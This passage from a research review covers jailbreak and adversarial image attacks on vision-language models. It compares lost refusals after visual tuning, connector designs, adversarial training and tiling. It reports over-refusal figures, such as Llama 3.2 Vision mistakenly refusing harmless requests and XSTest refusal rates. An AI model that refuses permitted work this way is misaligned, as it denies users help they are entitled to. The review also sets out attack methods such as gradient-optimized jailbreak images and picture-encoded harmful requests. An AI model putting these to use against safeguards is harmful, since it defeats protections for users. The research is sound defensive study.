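Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the most likely explanation is forgetting. Visual instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions about images but includes few examples of refusal, so nothing preserves the model's earlier refusal behavior as its weights adapt. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly, because the models gained an image input as well as new weights. The Qwen comparison is also imperfect because Qwen-VL's developers list the base model Qwen-7B as its backbone,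 so Qwen-Chat may share a base model with Qwen-VL-Chat rather than being its starting point.

A more controlled experiment comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, who trained Llama 2 Chat on LLaVA's data themselves. They first removed every example that a text classifier or an image classifier flagged as unsafe. They then tested the model on text alone, before and after the training:

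| Test | Llama 2 Chat | After training on images |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Refusals of harmless questions, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |

Since these tests used no images, the change in the weights must have caused the loss of refusals. The training data was filtered, so harmful examples are an unlikely cause. The last row shows that the model also became much less overcautious, so some of the change was an improvement.

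Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network the loss of refusals occurred. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing harmful requests. Freezing those layers during training preserved more of the model's refusals on text, while freezing the upper layers instead did not help. But the gain on harmful requests with images was modest, which suggests that Llama 2 Chat's safety tuning covered mainly text.

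Further training can have the same effect on a finished vision-language model. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that, in tests without altered images, the share of harmful requests a model failed to refuse rose from 0.38 percent to 45.38 percent after its language backbone was fine-tuned.

These measurements of lost refusals cover how often a model gives harmful answers without any gradient attack. They imply that many "safety-tuned" backbones in the Prismatic experiments were probably less safe than their names suggest. The similar step counts could therefore mean either that safety tuning makes little difference to an image attack or that little safety tuning remained.

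### The gap between image and text representations

Refusals could weaken even if the backbone's weights had not changed. A backbone learns to refuse from text, but visual tokens are unlike the vectors that represent words. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) reported that the distance between an image vector and a text vector in a version of LLaVA-1.5 was more than 30 times the distance between two text vectors. Adding such unfamiliar vectors to a harmful request may put the backbone into an internal state that its safety tuning never covered.

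Yang and colleagues measured this modality gap at every layer of the backbone with an existing metric:

gap = log Σₖ D(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

Here D is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. Across several open models, the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests accompanied by related web photographs. The correlation was 0.78 when the gap was measured before visual instruction tuning. Both figures come from about five models, and with five, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Several of the models were also close relatives with the same architecture.

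Their training experiment is better evidence. During the stage in which only the projector learns, they added a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors:

total loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance

The constant α keeps the penalty from overwhelming the captioning loss. The backbone and training data were the same with and without the penalty, so the experiment is a controlled change to how the projector learns. It used no safety examples.

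| Model | Web photographs, without → with penalty | Gradient-altered images, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.3 → 52.0% | 59.1 → 48.0% |
| ShareGPT4V | 47.2 → 36.4% | 31.5 → 26.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.7 → 38.3% | 59.5 → 14.8% |

The percentages are rates of unsafe answers. Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 26.1 percent of the same requests without an image, so the penalty recovered only some of LLaVA's lost refusals. On another test, where the harmful request is written inside the image, LLaVA's rate fell only from 59.0 to 58.8 percent.

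Only the last column involves gradient attacks, and it is a weak test of them. On LLaVA and ShareGPT4V, the optimized images produced fewer unsafe answers than ordinary web photographs, so the optimization evidently added little. Yang and colleagues also do not say whether they optimized new images for the retrained models. If they reused old ones, part of the improvement may have occurred because those images did not transfer to the retrained models.

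Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, encoded harmful requests as sequences of pictures with a key for decoding them. This worked 40.9 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7 percent for an equivalent code in text. Although the attack uses no gradients, the difference suggests that safety training on text still doesn't carry over fully to images in more recent models.

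### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting but leaves the modality gap in place. Early developers often froze it to preserve the model's language skills, while later ones trained it because that improved performance on images. MiniGPT-4 keeps its backbone frozen, so the improvement that Yang and colleagues obtained on web photographs must have come through the visual tokens. However, their version was trained on less data than the original and could not follow the instructions in two of their benchmarks.

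The Llama 2 Chat results allow a rough comparison of fine-tuned and frozen backbones. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone, and its average rate of harmful answers to text prompts rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent without any attack. Qi and colleagues froze it, and their model's rate of toxic output was low with an ordinary image but more than five times higher with an optimized one. Freezing the backbone therefore seems to preserve ordinary refusals but not to make them robust to a gradient attack.

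The loss of refusals therefore cannot fully explain jailbreak images. It could still make an attack easier by lowering the initial optimization loss. None of these studies attacked frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same model with the same small budget, which would be necessary to measure that effect.

### White-box attacks after safety tuning on images

If the main problem were that models had lost their tendency to refuse, new safety tuning on images should fix it. VLGuard, a public dataset for this purpose, pairs harmful images and questions with safe answers. Lee and colleagues found that the order of training matters. When they mixed VLGuard into visual instruction tuning, the model gave harmful answers on 3.1 percent of tests with images but 44.8 percent of text-only tests. When they used VLGuard afterwards, both rates fell to 0.7 percent, but the model then refused 73.2 percent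 of harmless questions.

Those tests did not include gradient attacks, but two 2025 studies used them to optimize images against models that had already gone through the extra safety tuning. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 models tuned on VLGuard, with no limit on the pixel changes. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tuned LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on 200 harmful image-and-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples. It compared plain fine-tuning on safe answers to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

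Both groups used Qi and colleagues' toxic-sentence attack, along with attacks that optimize directly for compliance with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Study | Model | Safety tuning on images | Toxic-sentence attack | Compliance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 42.5 | 75 |
| | | VLGuard | 10 | 88 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 55 | 59 |
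| | | VLGuard | 7.5 | 36 |
| Weng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 64.5 | 84 |
| | | Fine-tuning | 19 | 76 |
| | | DPO | 12 | 33 |
| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 33.5 | 48.5 |
| | | Fine-tuning | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| | | DPO | 2 | 7 |

Safety tuning looks far more effective against the toxic-sentence attack than against the compliance attack. The toxic-sentence attack's success rate fell by at least two-thirds in every case, whereas the compliance attack remained nearly as successful on the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and became more successful on the one tuned with VLGuard. A likely reason is that an image optimized on toxic sentences weakens refusals only as a side effect, so moderately strengthening refusals is enough to stop it, while an attack aimed at compliance works directly against the strengthened refusals.

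VLGuard worked much better against attacks that don't use gradients. On the two LLaVA models that Yin and colleagues tested, it cut the average success rate of requests written inside images from 43 to 1 percent. A benchmark of such requests would greatly overstate how well the same models resist optimized images.

DPO reduced the compliance attack by 61 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and by 86 percent on LLaVA-1.6. Safety tuning can therefore affect white-box susceptibility, and the tuning method matters as well as the data. The test may favor DPO because Weng and colleagues drew both the harmful training requests and the test requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

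### Training a backbone on attacked inputs

Ordinary safety tuning teaches a model to refuse the inputs it sees in training. Adversarial training also covers the inputs around them, by solving a nested problem:

minimize over the weights θ: the largest loss L(θ, x + δ) that any allowed change δ can cause

In each round, the algorithm searches for a change δ that makes a refusal unlikely, then updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. This should make the model's answer less sensitive to changes in the input, which ordinary tuning doesn't necessarily do.

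Yin and colleagues provide the most direct test of the backbone's role. They applied two existing methods to the language model alone, then connected it to the usual encoder and adapter. One method, R2D2, trains on attacks made of words. The other, CAT, changes the vectors that represent the words, which can take continuous values as visual tokens do. On average across six models from the MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA families, the results were:

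| Training of the language model | Toxic-sentence attack | Compliance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| R2D2 | 12.0% | 32.0% |
| CAT | 4.6% | 19.8% |

Changing only the backbone cut the success of an unlimited image attack by more than two-thirds, even though the training used no images. This is strong evidence that the backbone affects susceptibility, and it means that the uniform failures in the Prismatic experiments do not show that every backbone would be as vulnerable. However, the effect varied between models. After CAT, the compliance attack succeeded 4 percent of the time on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA but 50 percent of the time on the MiniGPT-4 of the same size.

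Yin and colleagues' own method, SafeMLLM, trains the adapter together with the language model. It adds adversarial vectors before and after the request to stand in for an image attack and a text attack. This reduced the average success rate of the compliance attack to 1.5 percent. Weng and colleagues combined adversarial training with DPO, which reduced the success rate of their compliance attack on LLaVA-1.5 from 84 to 0.5 percent. A variant that changed the backbone's internal states instead of the image during training reduced the rate to 2 percent.

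Weng and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of harmful requests. In the original LLaVA-1.5, a jailbreak image moved them towards the representations of harmless requests. Adversarial training reduced this shift, but plain fine-tuning did not. This fits the idea that an optimized image works by making the backbone represent a harmful request as harmless, although a two-dimensional plot of a large network's states is only suggestive.

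A stronger search might still find more jailbreak images, since adversarial training can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing every image that works. Weng and colleagues' full method also lowered scores on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, from 29.9 to 24.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 43.1 to 37.6 for LLaVA-1.6. They suggest the training made the models more conservative, so some of the resistance may come from a greater tendency to refuse requests of any kind.

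## Experiments on the connector: linear projectors, query transformers and cross-attention

Adversarial training of the language backbone alone can make a vision-language model much harder to jailbreak. There is less evidence on the connector, and almost all of it comes from attacks that degrade a model's performance rather than jailbreak it. In the most direct study, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a Q-Former adds its own weakness to a model and an MLP projector does not. They recommend projectors wherever security matters.

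### Disturbing the encoder's output or the connector's output

Zhang and colleagues ran two degradation attacks on each model. The encoder attack alters an image to disturb the encoder's output as much as possible, and the connector attack does the same to the connector's output. The full model then answers questions about both altered images. If the connector attack does more damage, they infer that the connector has made the model more vulnerable.

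The test used 2,000 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Answers were scored by their agreement with human answers. The table gives the scores under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The last column is the encoder-attack score minus the connector-attack score, so a positive number means the connector attack did more damage.

| Model | Connector | Clean | Encoder attack | Connector attack | Extra damage |
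|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MLP | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 | −2.4 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | Q-Former | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 | 3.5 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | Q-Former | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | Q-Former | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 | 12.6 |

The sign of the last column depends only on the connector. Scores varied little across five repeated runs, so these differences are not noise. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second type of attack, which penalizes large changes to the image but sets no fixed limit on them. The signs were the same, but the extra damage grew to 25.2 points with FlanT5-XL and 30.0 with FlanT5-XXL, while the Vicuna versions stayed at 3.4 and 6.0.

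### Differences between and within model families

LLaVA looks far more robust than InstructBLIP even under the encoder attack. It lost 8.0 points at both model sizes, while the InstructBLIP models lost between 26 and 31. This gap is larger than any extra damage in the table, but it is weak evidence about connectors because InstructBLIP also has a different encoder, a lower resolution and different training data. The gap could come from a Q-Former that amplifies the disturbance or from an encoder that is easier to disturb.

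Comparing two attacks on the same model avoids this problem because the encoder, resolution, backbone and questions are all the same, so the last column is the better evidence. It also shows that the type of connector does not determine the size of the effect. All four InstructBLIP models have the same Q-Former design, and their encoders differ only in a final normalization layer. The encoder attack left the four models within 3 points of each other, but the connector attack spread them over more than 10 points. The extra damage from the connector attack was 12.6 points with FlanT5-XXL and only 3.5 with Vicuna-7B.

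Either the Q-Former's weights or the backbone could explain this spread. Each InstructBLIP model has its own trained Q-Former, and FlanT5, unlike Vicuna, has a separate text encoder that processes the visual tokens before the model generates text. The lowest scores may also reflect a breakdown in the answers. Many VQA v2 questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that answered "yes" regardless of the image would probably score higher than the 11.5 that FlanT5-XXL got under the second attack.

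Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps separate what Q-Formers share from what is specific to one model. They trained a Q-Former from scratch with the target's encoder but a different backbone, Meta's OPT, and optimized images against it. This represents an attacker who knows only the encoder and the type of connector. On the four InstructBLIP models, these images did 2.7 to 3.5 points more damage than the encoder attack.

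For Vicuna-7B, that is nearly all of the extra damage from attacking the model's own Q-Former, but for FlanT5-XXL it is only 3.3 of 12.6 points. Separately trained Q-Formers seem to share a weakness that accounts for about 3 points in this test, and the FlanT5 models seem to have a larger one of their own. The shared weakness may be somewhat larger than 3 points, since an attack usually loses strength when it is developed on a substitute. Using three substitute Q-Formers together lowered the average score to 38.2, compared with 40.4 for one and 43.5 for the encoder attack.

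Zhang and colleagues attacked four LLaVA-1.6 models through substitute projectors, either taken from LLaVA-1.5 or trained from scratch. In every case, the images did less damage than those from the encoder attack.

They also report severe drops in InstructBLIP's performance on other tasks. For example, its accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs fell from 81.0 to 14.9 percent. They give no encoder-attack result for these tasks, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to the Q-Former.

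### What the extra damage measures

Extra damage from the connector attack does not necessarily mean that the connector is weaker. For a small change δ to the image, the encoder attack maximizes the size of Eδ and the connector attack maximizes the size of CEδ, where E and C are the Jacobians of the encoder and the connector. If a projector stretched every direction equally, the two attacks would produce the same image and do the same damage. The LLaVA results are close to this. A Q-Former responds strongly to some features and ignores others, so part of the change produced by the encoder attack never reaches the backbone.

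Suppose an encoder has only two features, and an attacker can change the first by 10 units or the second by 4. The encoder attack makes the larger change, to the first feature. If the connector passes on both features, the backbone receives a disturbance of 10, and attacking the connector adds nothing. If the connector passes on only the second feature, the encoder attack has no effect, and the connector attack produces a disturbance of 4. By Zhang and colleagues' test, this second connector adds a weakness, even though it reduces the worst disturbance from 10 to 4.

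InstructBLIP is clearly not as well protected as this example, since the encoder attack alone caused a drop of at least 26 points. But the example shows that extra damage can come from a selective connector as well as from one that amplifies disturbances. The experiment does establish that attackers gain from knowing that a model has a Q-Former, and that tests aimed only at the encoder will make such a model look safer than it is.

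*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* reports a similar mismatch in models that discard or merge visual tokens to save computation. Earlier attacks disturbed all the tokens, but the model answered from the reduced set. An attack that concentrated on the tokens most likely to survive compression lowered accuracy more than the earlier attacks did, even when the attacker didn't know which compression method the model used.

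Some evidence also suggests that a Q-Former can help an attacker when the target does not have one. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) optimized images to make models describe a scene of the attacker's choice. They used the target's public encoder and a Q-Former that had not yet been connected to any language model. The table compares their success rates with those of the best of five attacks that used only pretrained encoders.

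| Target | Connector | Best encoder-only attack | With a Q-Former | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% | 12.9 points |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% | 6.4 points |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8% | 87.2% | 12.4 points |
| LLaVA | Linear projector | 49.5% | 51.9% | 2.4 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | Linear projector | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

The gains are larger on average for targets with a Q-Former, which fits a shared weakness. But LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which have no Q-Former, also benefit, so some of the gain must have another source. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the Q-Former's training on image-and-text pairs, which teaches it to capture more of a picture's meaning than the encoder's output alone does. The same explanation could account for part of the extra damage that Zhang and colleagues measured on InstructBLIP, but they did not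 test LLaVA with images optimized through a Q-Former.

### Fewer tokens and selected tokens

InstructBLIP's backbone receives 32 visual tokens and LLaVA-1.5's receives 576. A model with fewer tokens might be easier to disturb regardless of its connector, because each token carries more of the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this by averaging neighboring visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 2 × 2 blocks, which left 144 tokens, and 4 × 4 blocks, which left 36.

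| Visual tokens | Clean | Encoder attack | Connector attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| 144 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| 36 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

With 36 tokens, the connector attack still did slightly less damage than the encoder attack, and the score fell no further from its clean value than with all 576 tokens. This controlled change to a single model largely rules out token count as the reason for InstructBLIP's extra damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former's structure must be the cause, and they suggest pooling as a safer way to save computation.

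However, pooling differs from a Q-Former in more than one way. Pooling gives every token in a block the same weight, whatever the image shows. A Q-Former calculates its weights from the image, so an attacker can change which features it draws on as well as the features themselves. The pooled model also passes 147,456 numbers to the backbone (36 tokens of 4,096 each), six times the Q-Former's 24,576.

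Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of selection more directly in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*. They left the weights of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL unchanged and added a step that keeps only the visual tokens receiving the most attention from the text. Even random noise in the image reduced accuracy more with this step than without it, and the loss grew as they kept fewer tokens.

They then gave the model the noisy image but forced it to keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean one. Most of the lost accuracy returned, so the noise had done its damage mainly by changing which tokens the model kept, and much less by corrupting the tokens themselves. An attack designed to disrupt how the model ranks tokens raised their measure of compression-specific harm to an average of 47.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for ordinary attacks.

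This suggests a plausible reason for the Q-Former's extra weakness, but the analogy is loose. The selection step keeps or drops each token entirely and was added to models that had never been trained with it, whereas a Q-Former combines information from all the features using continuous weights learned in training.

Choosing which visual tokens to keep can also improve robustness. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) presents a pruning method, OOD-VTP, that improved Qwen2.5-VL's results on a question-answering test and a safety test, both on clean images and under the attack designed for compressed models. The comparison included the uncompressed model and an older pruning method. The effect of compression therefore seems to depend on which tokens a model discards, and a rule that compressed connectors are less secure is probably too broad.

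### Projectors and cross-attention under a stronger attack

Zhang and colleagues describe MLP projectors as robust, but their LLaVA scores support this only for the two attacks they used, and they acknowledge that they tried only basic methods. Both attacks disturb an intermediate output without taking the model's answer into account, and much of the disturbance may therefore not change what the model writes.

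In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo by optimizing the image through the whole model to make the correct answers unlikely. OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo, passes visual features to the language model through cross-attention. Both models use the original CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. The VQA v2 rows give accuracy, and the COCO rows give a score for how closely the model's captions match human ones.

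| Model | Test | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (MLP) | VQA v2 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B (cross-attention) | VQA v2 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (MLP) | COCO captions | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B (cross-attention) | COCO captions | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

At half of Zhang and colleagues' budget, this attack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with no correct answers, although the model had scored 71.2 under their connector attack. A model that simply couldn't use the image would still guess some answers correctly, so the attack must have driven it away from the right ones. A projector therefore offers no real protection against an attacker who has all the weights, and the advice to prefer one can apply only when attackers know less about the model.

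The same results allow a fairly close comparison of LLaVA's MLP projector with OpenFlamingo's cross-attention, since both models use the same encoder. At 2/255, each model kept about 4 percent of its original VQA accuracy. However, the models differ in backbone (Vicuna in LLaVA, MPT in OpenFlamingo) and training data, so the match could in principle result from effects that cancel out. Scores this close to zero also leave little room for a difference to appear, so budgets below 2/255 would be more informative.

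### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision looks more favorable to cross-attention. Llama 3.2 Vision has a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of its language model. Under an attack designed to increase each model's loss on 500 VQA v2 questions, LLaVA's score fell by up to 36.0 points, while Llama 3.2 Vision's fell by at most 10.4.

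But Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 42.8 percent of the questions correctly before any attack, compared with 87.4 percent for LLaVA. The same drop in percentage points is therefore a larger share of Llama 3.2 Vision's initial accuracy. The table shows both measures.

| Budget | LLaVA: points lost | LLaVA: share of clean score | Llama 3.2 Vision: points lost | Llama 3.2 Vision: share of clean score |
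|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.0 | 8% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 8.4 | 10% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 10.6 | 12% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 20.0 | 23% | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 36.0 | 41% | 10.2 | 25% |

Llama 3.2 Vision lost a larger share of its score than LLaVA at the three smaller budgets, where an attacker could hope to hide the changes. LLaVA did worse only when the attack could change the picture beyond recognition.

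The low clean score causes a second problem that calculating shares does not fix. Meta reports 75.2 percent for Llama 3.2 Vision on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attribute their lower score mainly to their own implementation, such as the prompt format. If the model failed many questions for such reasons, the ones it still answered correctly may be unrepresentative. Some may be answerable without relying much on the image, so altering it would have little effect on those answers.

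Refusals could have lowered the score as well, because a model that declines to answer a question both before and after an attack would appear perfectly robust on it. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested several kinds of jailbreak in *Seeing the Threat* and found that Llama 3.2 Vision failed to follow instructions 76 percent of the time, often because it mistook a harmless request for one about a person's identity and gave a stock refusal. Fox and colleagues do not report how often such refusals occurred in their test.

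The attack was also weak. At 255/255 it could replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly. Llama 3.2 Vision did better at 128/255 than at 4/255, although the margin of error with 500 questions is 3 to 4 points, which may explain part of the difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance collapsed at 4/255 under Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, which suggests that a stronger attack would reduce both models' accuracy much further. Even a strong attack would not separate the effect of cross-attention from the effects of the models' other differences.

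### Jailbreak experiments that change the connector

No published jailbreak experiment appears to replace one type of connector with another while keeping the rest of the model the same. Jailbreak images work on models with a Q-Former and on models with a linear projector, but these comparisons are between whole models, so they don't isolate the connector's effect.

More recent comparisons have the same limitation. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tests a jailbreak method on Qwen-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 and presents them as diverse architectures, but the three models have different encoders and do not share a backbone. Its labels could also mislead readers who sort the results by connector. It lists MiniGPT-4 with a single linear layer, omitting the Q-Former, and Qwen-VL with cross-attention, although Qwen-VL's connector is in effect a small query transformer.

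The closest experiments vary how a connector is trained rather than which type is used. *E²AT* (2025) applies adversarial training to the projector and the language model together and reports attack success rates close to zero on three models. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the projector's training. Both results suggest that a connector's weights affect how easily a model can be jailbroken.

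The degradation results cannot show how easily an attacker could steer a model with a Q-Former towards a harmful answer. A Q-Former could be easy to disturb but hard to steer, because the attacker has to work through only 32 tokens, or it could be easy to steer, because its training makes those tokens especially informative to a language model. The largest effects in the degradation experiments also involve FlanT5, while Qi and colleagues' jailbreak tests of InstructBLIP used the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna version, where the extra damage was only 5.1 points.

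A direct test would train a linear projector, a Q-Former and a cross-attention adapter with the same encoder, backbone and data, then run a jailbreak attack on each model at several small budgets. Each connector would need more than one training run, because a single model of each type could easily give the wrong ranking. The extra damage varied by 9 points even among the four InstructBLIP models, which share a Q-Former design.

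## Experiments on image resolution, tiling, vision encoder type and model size

The Prismatic family, which allowed controlled tests of the language backbone, also includes models that differ mainly in image resolution, vision encoder or backbone size. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran degradation attacks on these models and concluded that neither higher resolution nor a larger backbone makes a model more robust. They measured only wrong answers, and several of their figures suggest that the attacks missed the most damaging images.

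The experiments used three white-box attacks designed to make the correct answer unlikely. The weakest, FGSM, changes the image in a single step. PGD takes many small steps, and Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size as it runs. Each attack was run at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on 1,000 examples from each of six tests, two of image captioning and four of question answering.

### Resolution

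The resolution test compared CLIP encoders at 224 and 336 pixels, and SigLIP encoders at 224 and 384 pixels. SigLIP is a Google network trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. All the models used the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna as their language backbone. The table shows how closely their captions for COCO photographs matched human captions when the photographs were attacked with Auto-PGD.

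| Encoder | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 px | 116.4 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, 336 px | 119.0 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP, 224 px | 118.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| SigLIP, 384 px | 124.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the 336-pixel CLIP model scored twice as high as the 224-pixel one. At 4/255, the 224-pixel model did better, keeping 75 percent of its original score compared with 25 percent for the 336-pixel model. The lower resolution also did better at this level on five of the six tests for each encoder.

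Testing at a single budget isn't enough to determine which model is more robust, because each model's score falls steeply over some range of budgets and then levels off near zero. Both CLIP models had already collapsed by 8/255, so comparing them there means comparing nearly useless captions. A better measure would be the budget at which a model loses half its score. That budget is between 4/255 and 8/255 for the 224-pixel CLIP model and below 4/255 for the 336-pixel model. By this measure, the lower-resolution model is more robust for both SigLIP and CLIP.

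However, the attacks were not consistently strong. The 336-pixel CLIP model scored higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, despite the larger attack budget. At 4/255, plain PGD lowered its score to 18.5, while the supposedly stronger Auto-PGD lowered it only to 30.2. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score to 3.1 at 4/255, so much of the 224-pixel model's score of 87.1 may be due to the attack failing to find an effective perturbation. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024), contains the same resolution figures, including the anomalies.

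The comparison also changes the encoder's weights and the number of visual tokens, since a 336-pixel CLIP encoder produces 576 tokens and a 224-pixel one produces 256. The number of tokens is probably not the main cause, because averaging LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens down to 36 hardly affected how much accuracy it lost under attack. No jailbreak experiment appears to have repeated the resolution test.

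### How tiling works

All of these models resize every image to one fixed size. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) contrasts such fixed-resolution models with dynamic-resolution ones, which adapt to the size of the input. Some dynamic models, such as Qwen2-VL, have an encoder that accepts images of different sizes. Others keep a fixed-size encoder and cut the image into tiles. Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, describe the usual procedure:

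1. The developer lists the permitted sizes, each made up of whole tiles. For a 336-pixel encoder, these might be 672 × 672, 336 × 672, 672 × 336, 1008 × 336 and 336 × 1008. The program chooses the one that best fits the image's proportions.
2. The program resizes the image to fit, usually keeping its proportions and filling any remaining space with blank pixels.
3. It cuts the result into tiles, and the encoder processes each one separately. The program then puts the features back in the order of the original image and removes those that represent only blank space.
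4. It also shrinks the whole image to 336 × 336, often without keeping its proportions, and encodes this reduced copy. The backbone receives the tokens from the copy and the tiles together.

A square image enlarged to 672 × 672 pixels yields four tiles and a smaller copy of the whole image. Each of the five becomes 576 visual tokens, for a total of 2,880. The tiles supply fine detail, and the copy shows how the parts fit together.

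For an attacker, this means that each pixel affects the answer by two routes. If the copy is treated as a shrunken version of the resized image, the gradient becomes:

∇L = Σₖ Tₖᵀ Eₖᵀ Cₖᵀ Bₖᵀ g + Rᵀ E₀ᵀ C₀ᵀ B₀ᵀ g

Here Tₖ cuts out tile k, and R makes the reduced copy. E, C and B are the Jacobians of the encoder, connector and backbone, and the subscript 0 marks those for the reduced copy.

A white-box attacker who needs a harmful pattern to work in both the tiles and the downscaled copy can adjust the two partly independently, although both adjustments have to fit within the same budget. For example, suppose the program makes the copy by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If the attacker brightens two of the four pixels and darkens the other two by the same amount, the tile changes but the copy stays the same. Three of the four independent ways to change a block have no effect on the copy.

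### Whether larger inputs help the attacker

The simplest argument against high resolution is that it gives an attacker more pixel values to change. A 672 × 672 color image has 1,354,752 of them, four times as many as a 336 × 336 one, and for a small perturbation budget the effect of an attack depends on the sum of the gradient over all of them.

More pixels do not necessarily make that sum larger, though. If an image doubles in width and height but the model still responds only to the same broad shapes, each pixel has about a quarter of its former influence and the total stays the same. The extra pixels increase the sum only if the model responds to detail that the smaller image couldn't hold. Developers use tiling to make models respond to such detail, so some increase in vulnerability is plausible. A user who uploads a small image gains less, because enlarging it doesn't give the user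 control over more pixels.

More visual tokens may also make adversarial images easier to optimize. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes an attack that makes models write extremely long answers. The attack depended on careful stabilization of the search with InstructBLIP but hardly at all with Qwen2-VL, and the paper attributes this to Qwen2-VL's larger number of visual tokens. That explanation is tentative because the two models differ in many other ways. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* gives another reason to worry about extra tokens. It prunes the visual tokens furthest from the backbone's representations of language, on the theory that these unfamiliar inputs make jailbreaks easier.

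However, extra tokens do not all have equal influence. Li and Zhang found that the attention between two tokens tends to weaken as they get farther apart in the input. With 2,880 visual tokens, those from the top left of the image can be very far from the user's text, so an attacker may gain little from controlling them.

The main argument for these more complicated pipelines is that an altered image must still work after resizing. *Seeing No Evil* tested this on finished jailbreak images for Qwen-VL, which has a fixed input size. The table gives attack success rates for the paper's method and an earlier one.

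| Change to the finished image | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| Resized to 0.9 times its size | 7% | 10% |
| Light JPEG compression | 5% | 6% |
| Slight random noise | 66% | 91% |

Resizing and compression tend to smooth away fine patterns, which may explain why they stopped the adversarial images from working while slight noise did not. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a similar benefit against degradation attacks. Randomly changing images before encoding raised the scores of ordinary models from near zero to about the level of models with attack-resistant encoders. In their test, the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the random changes.

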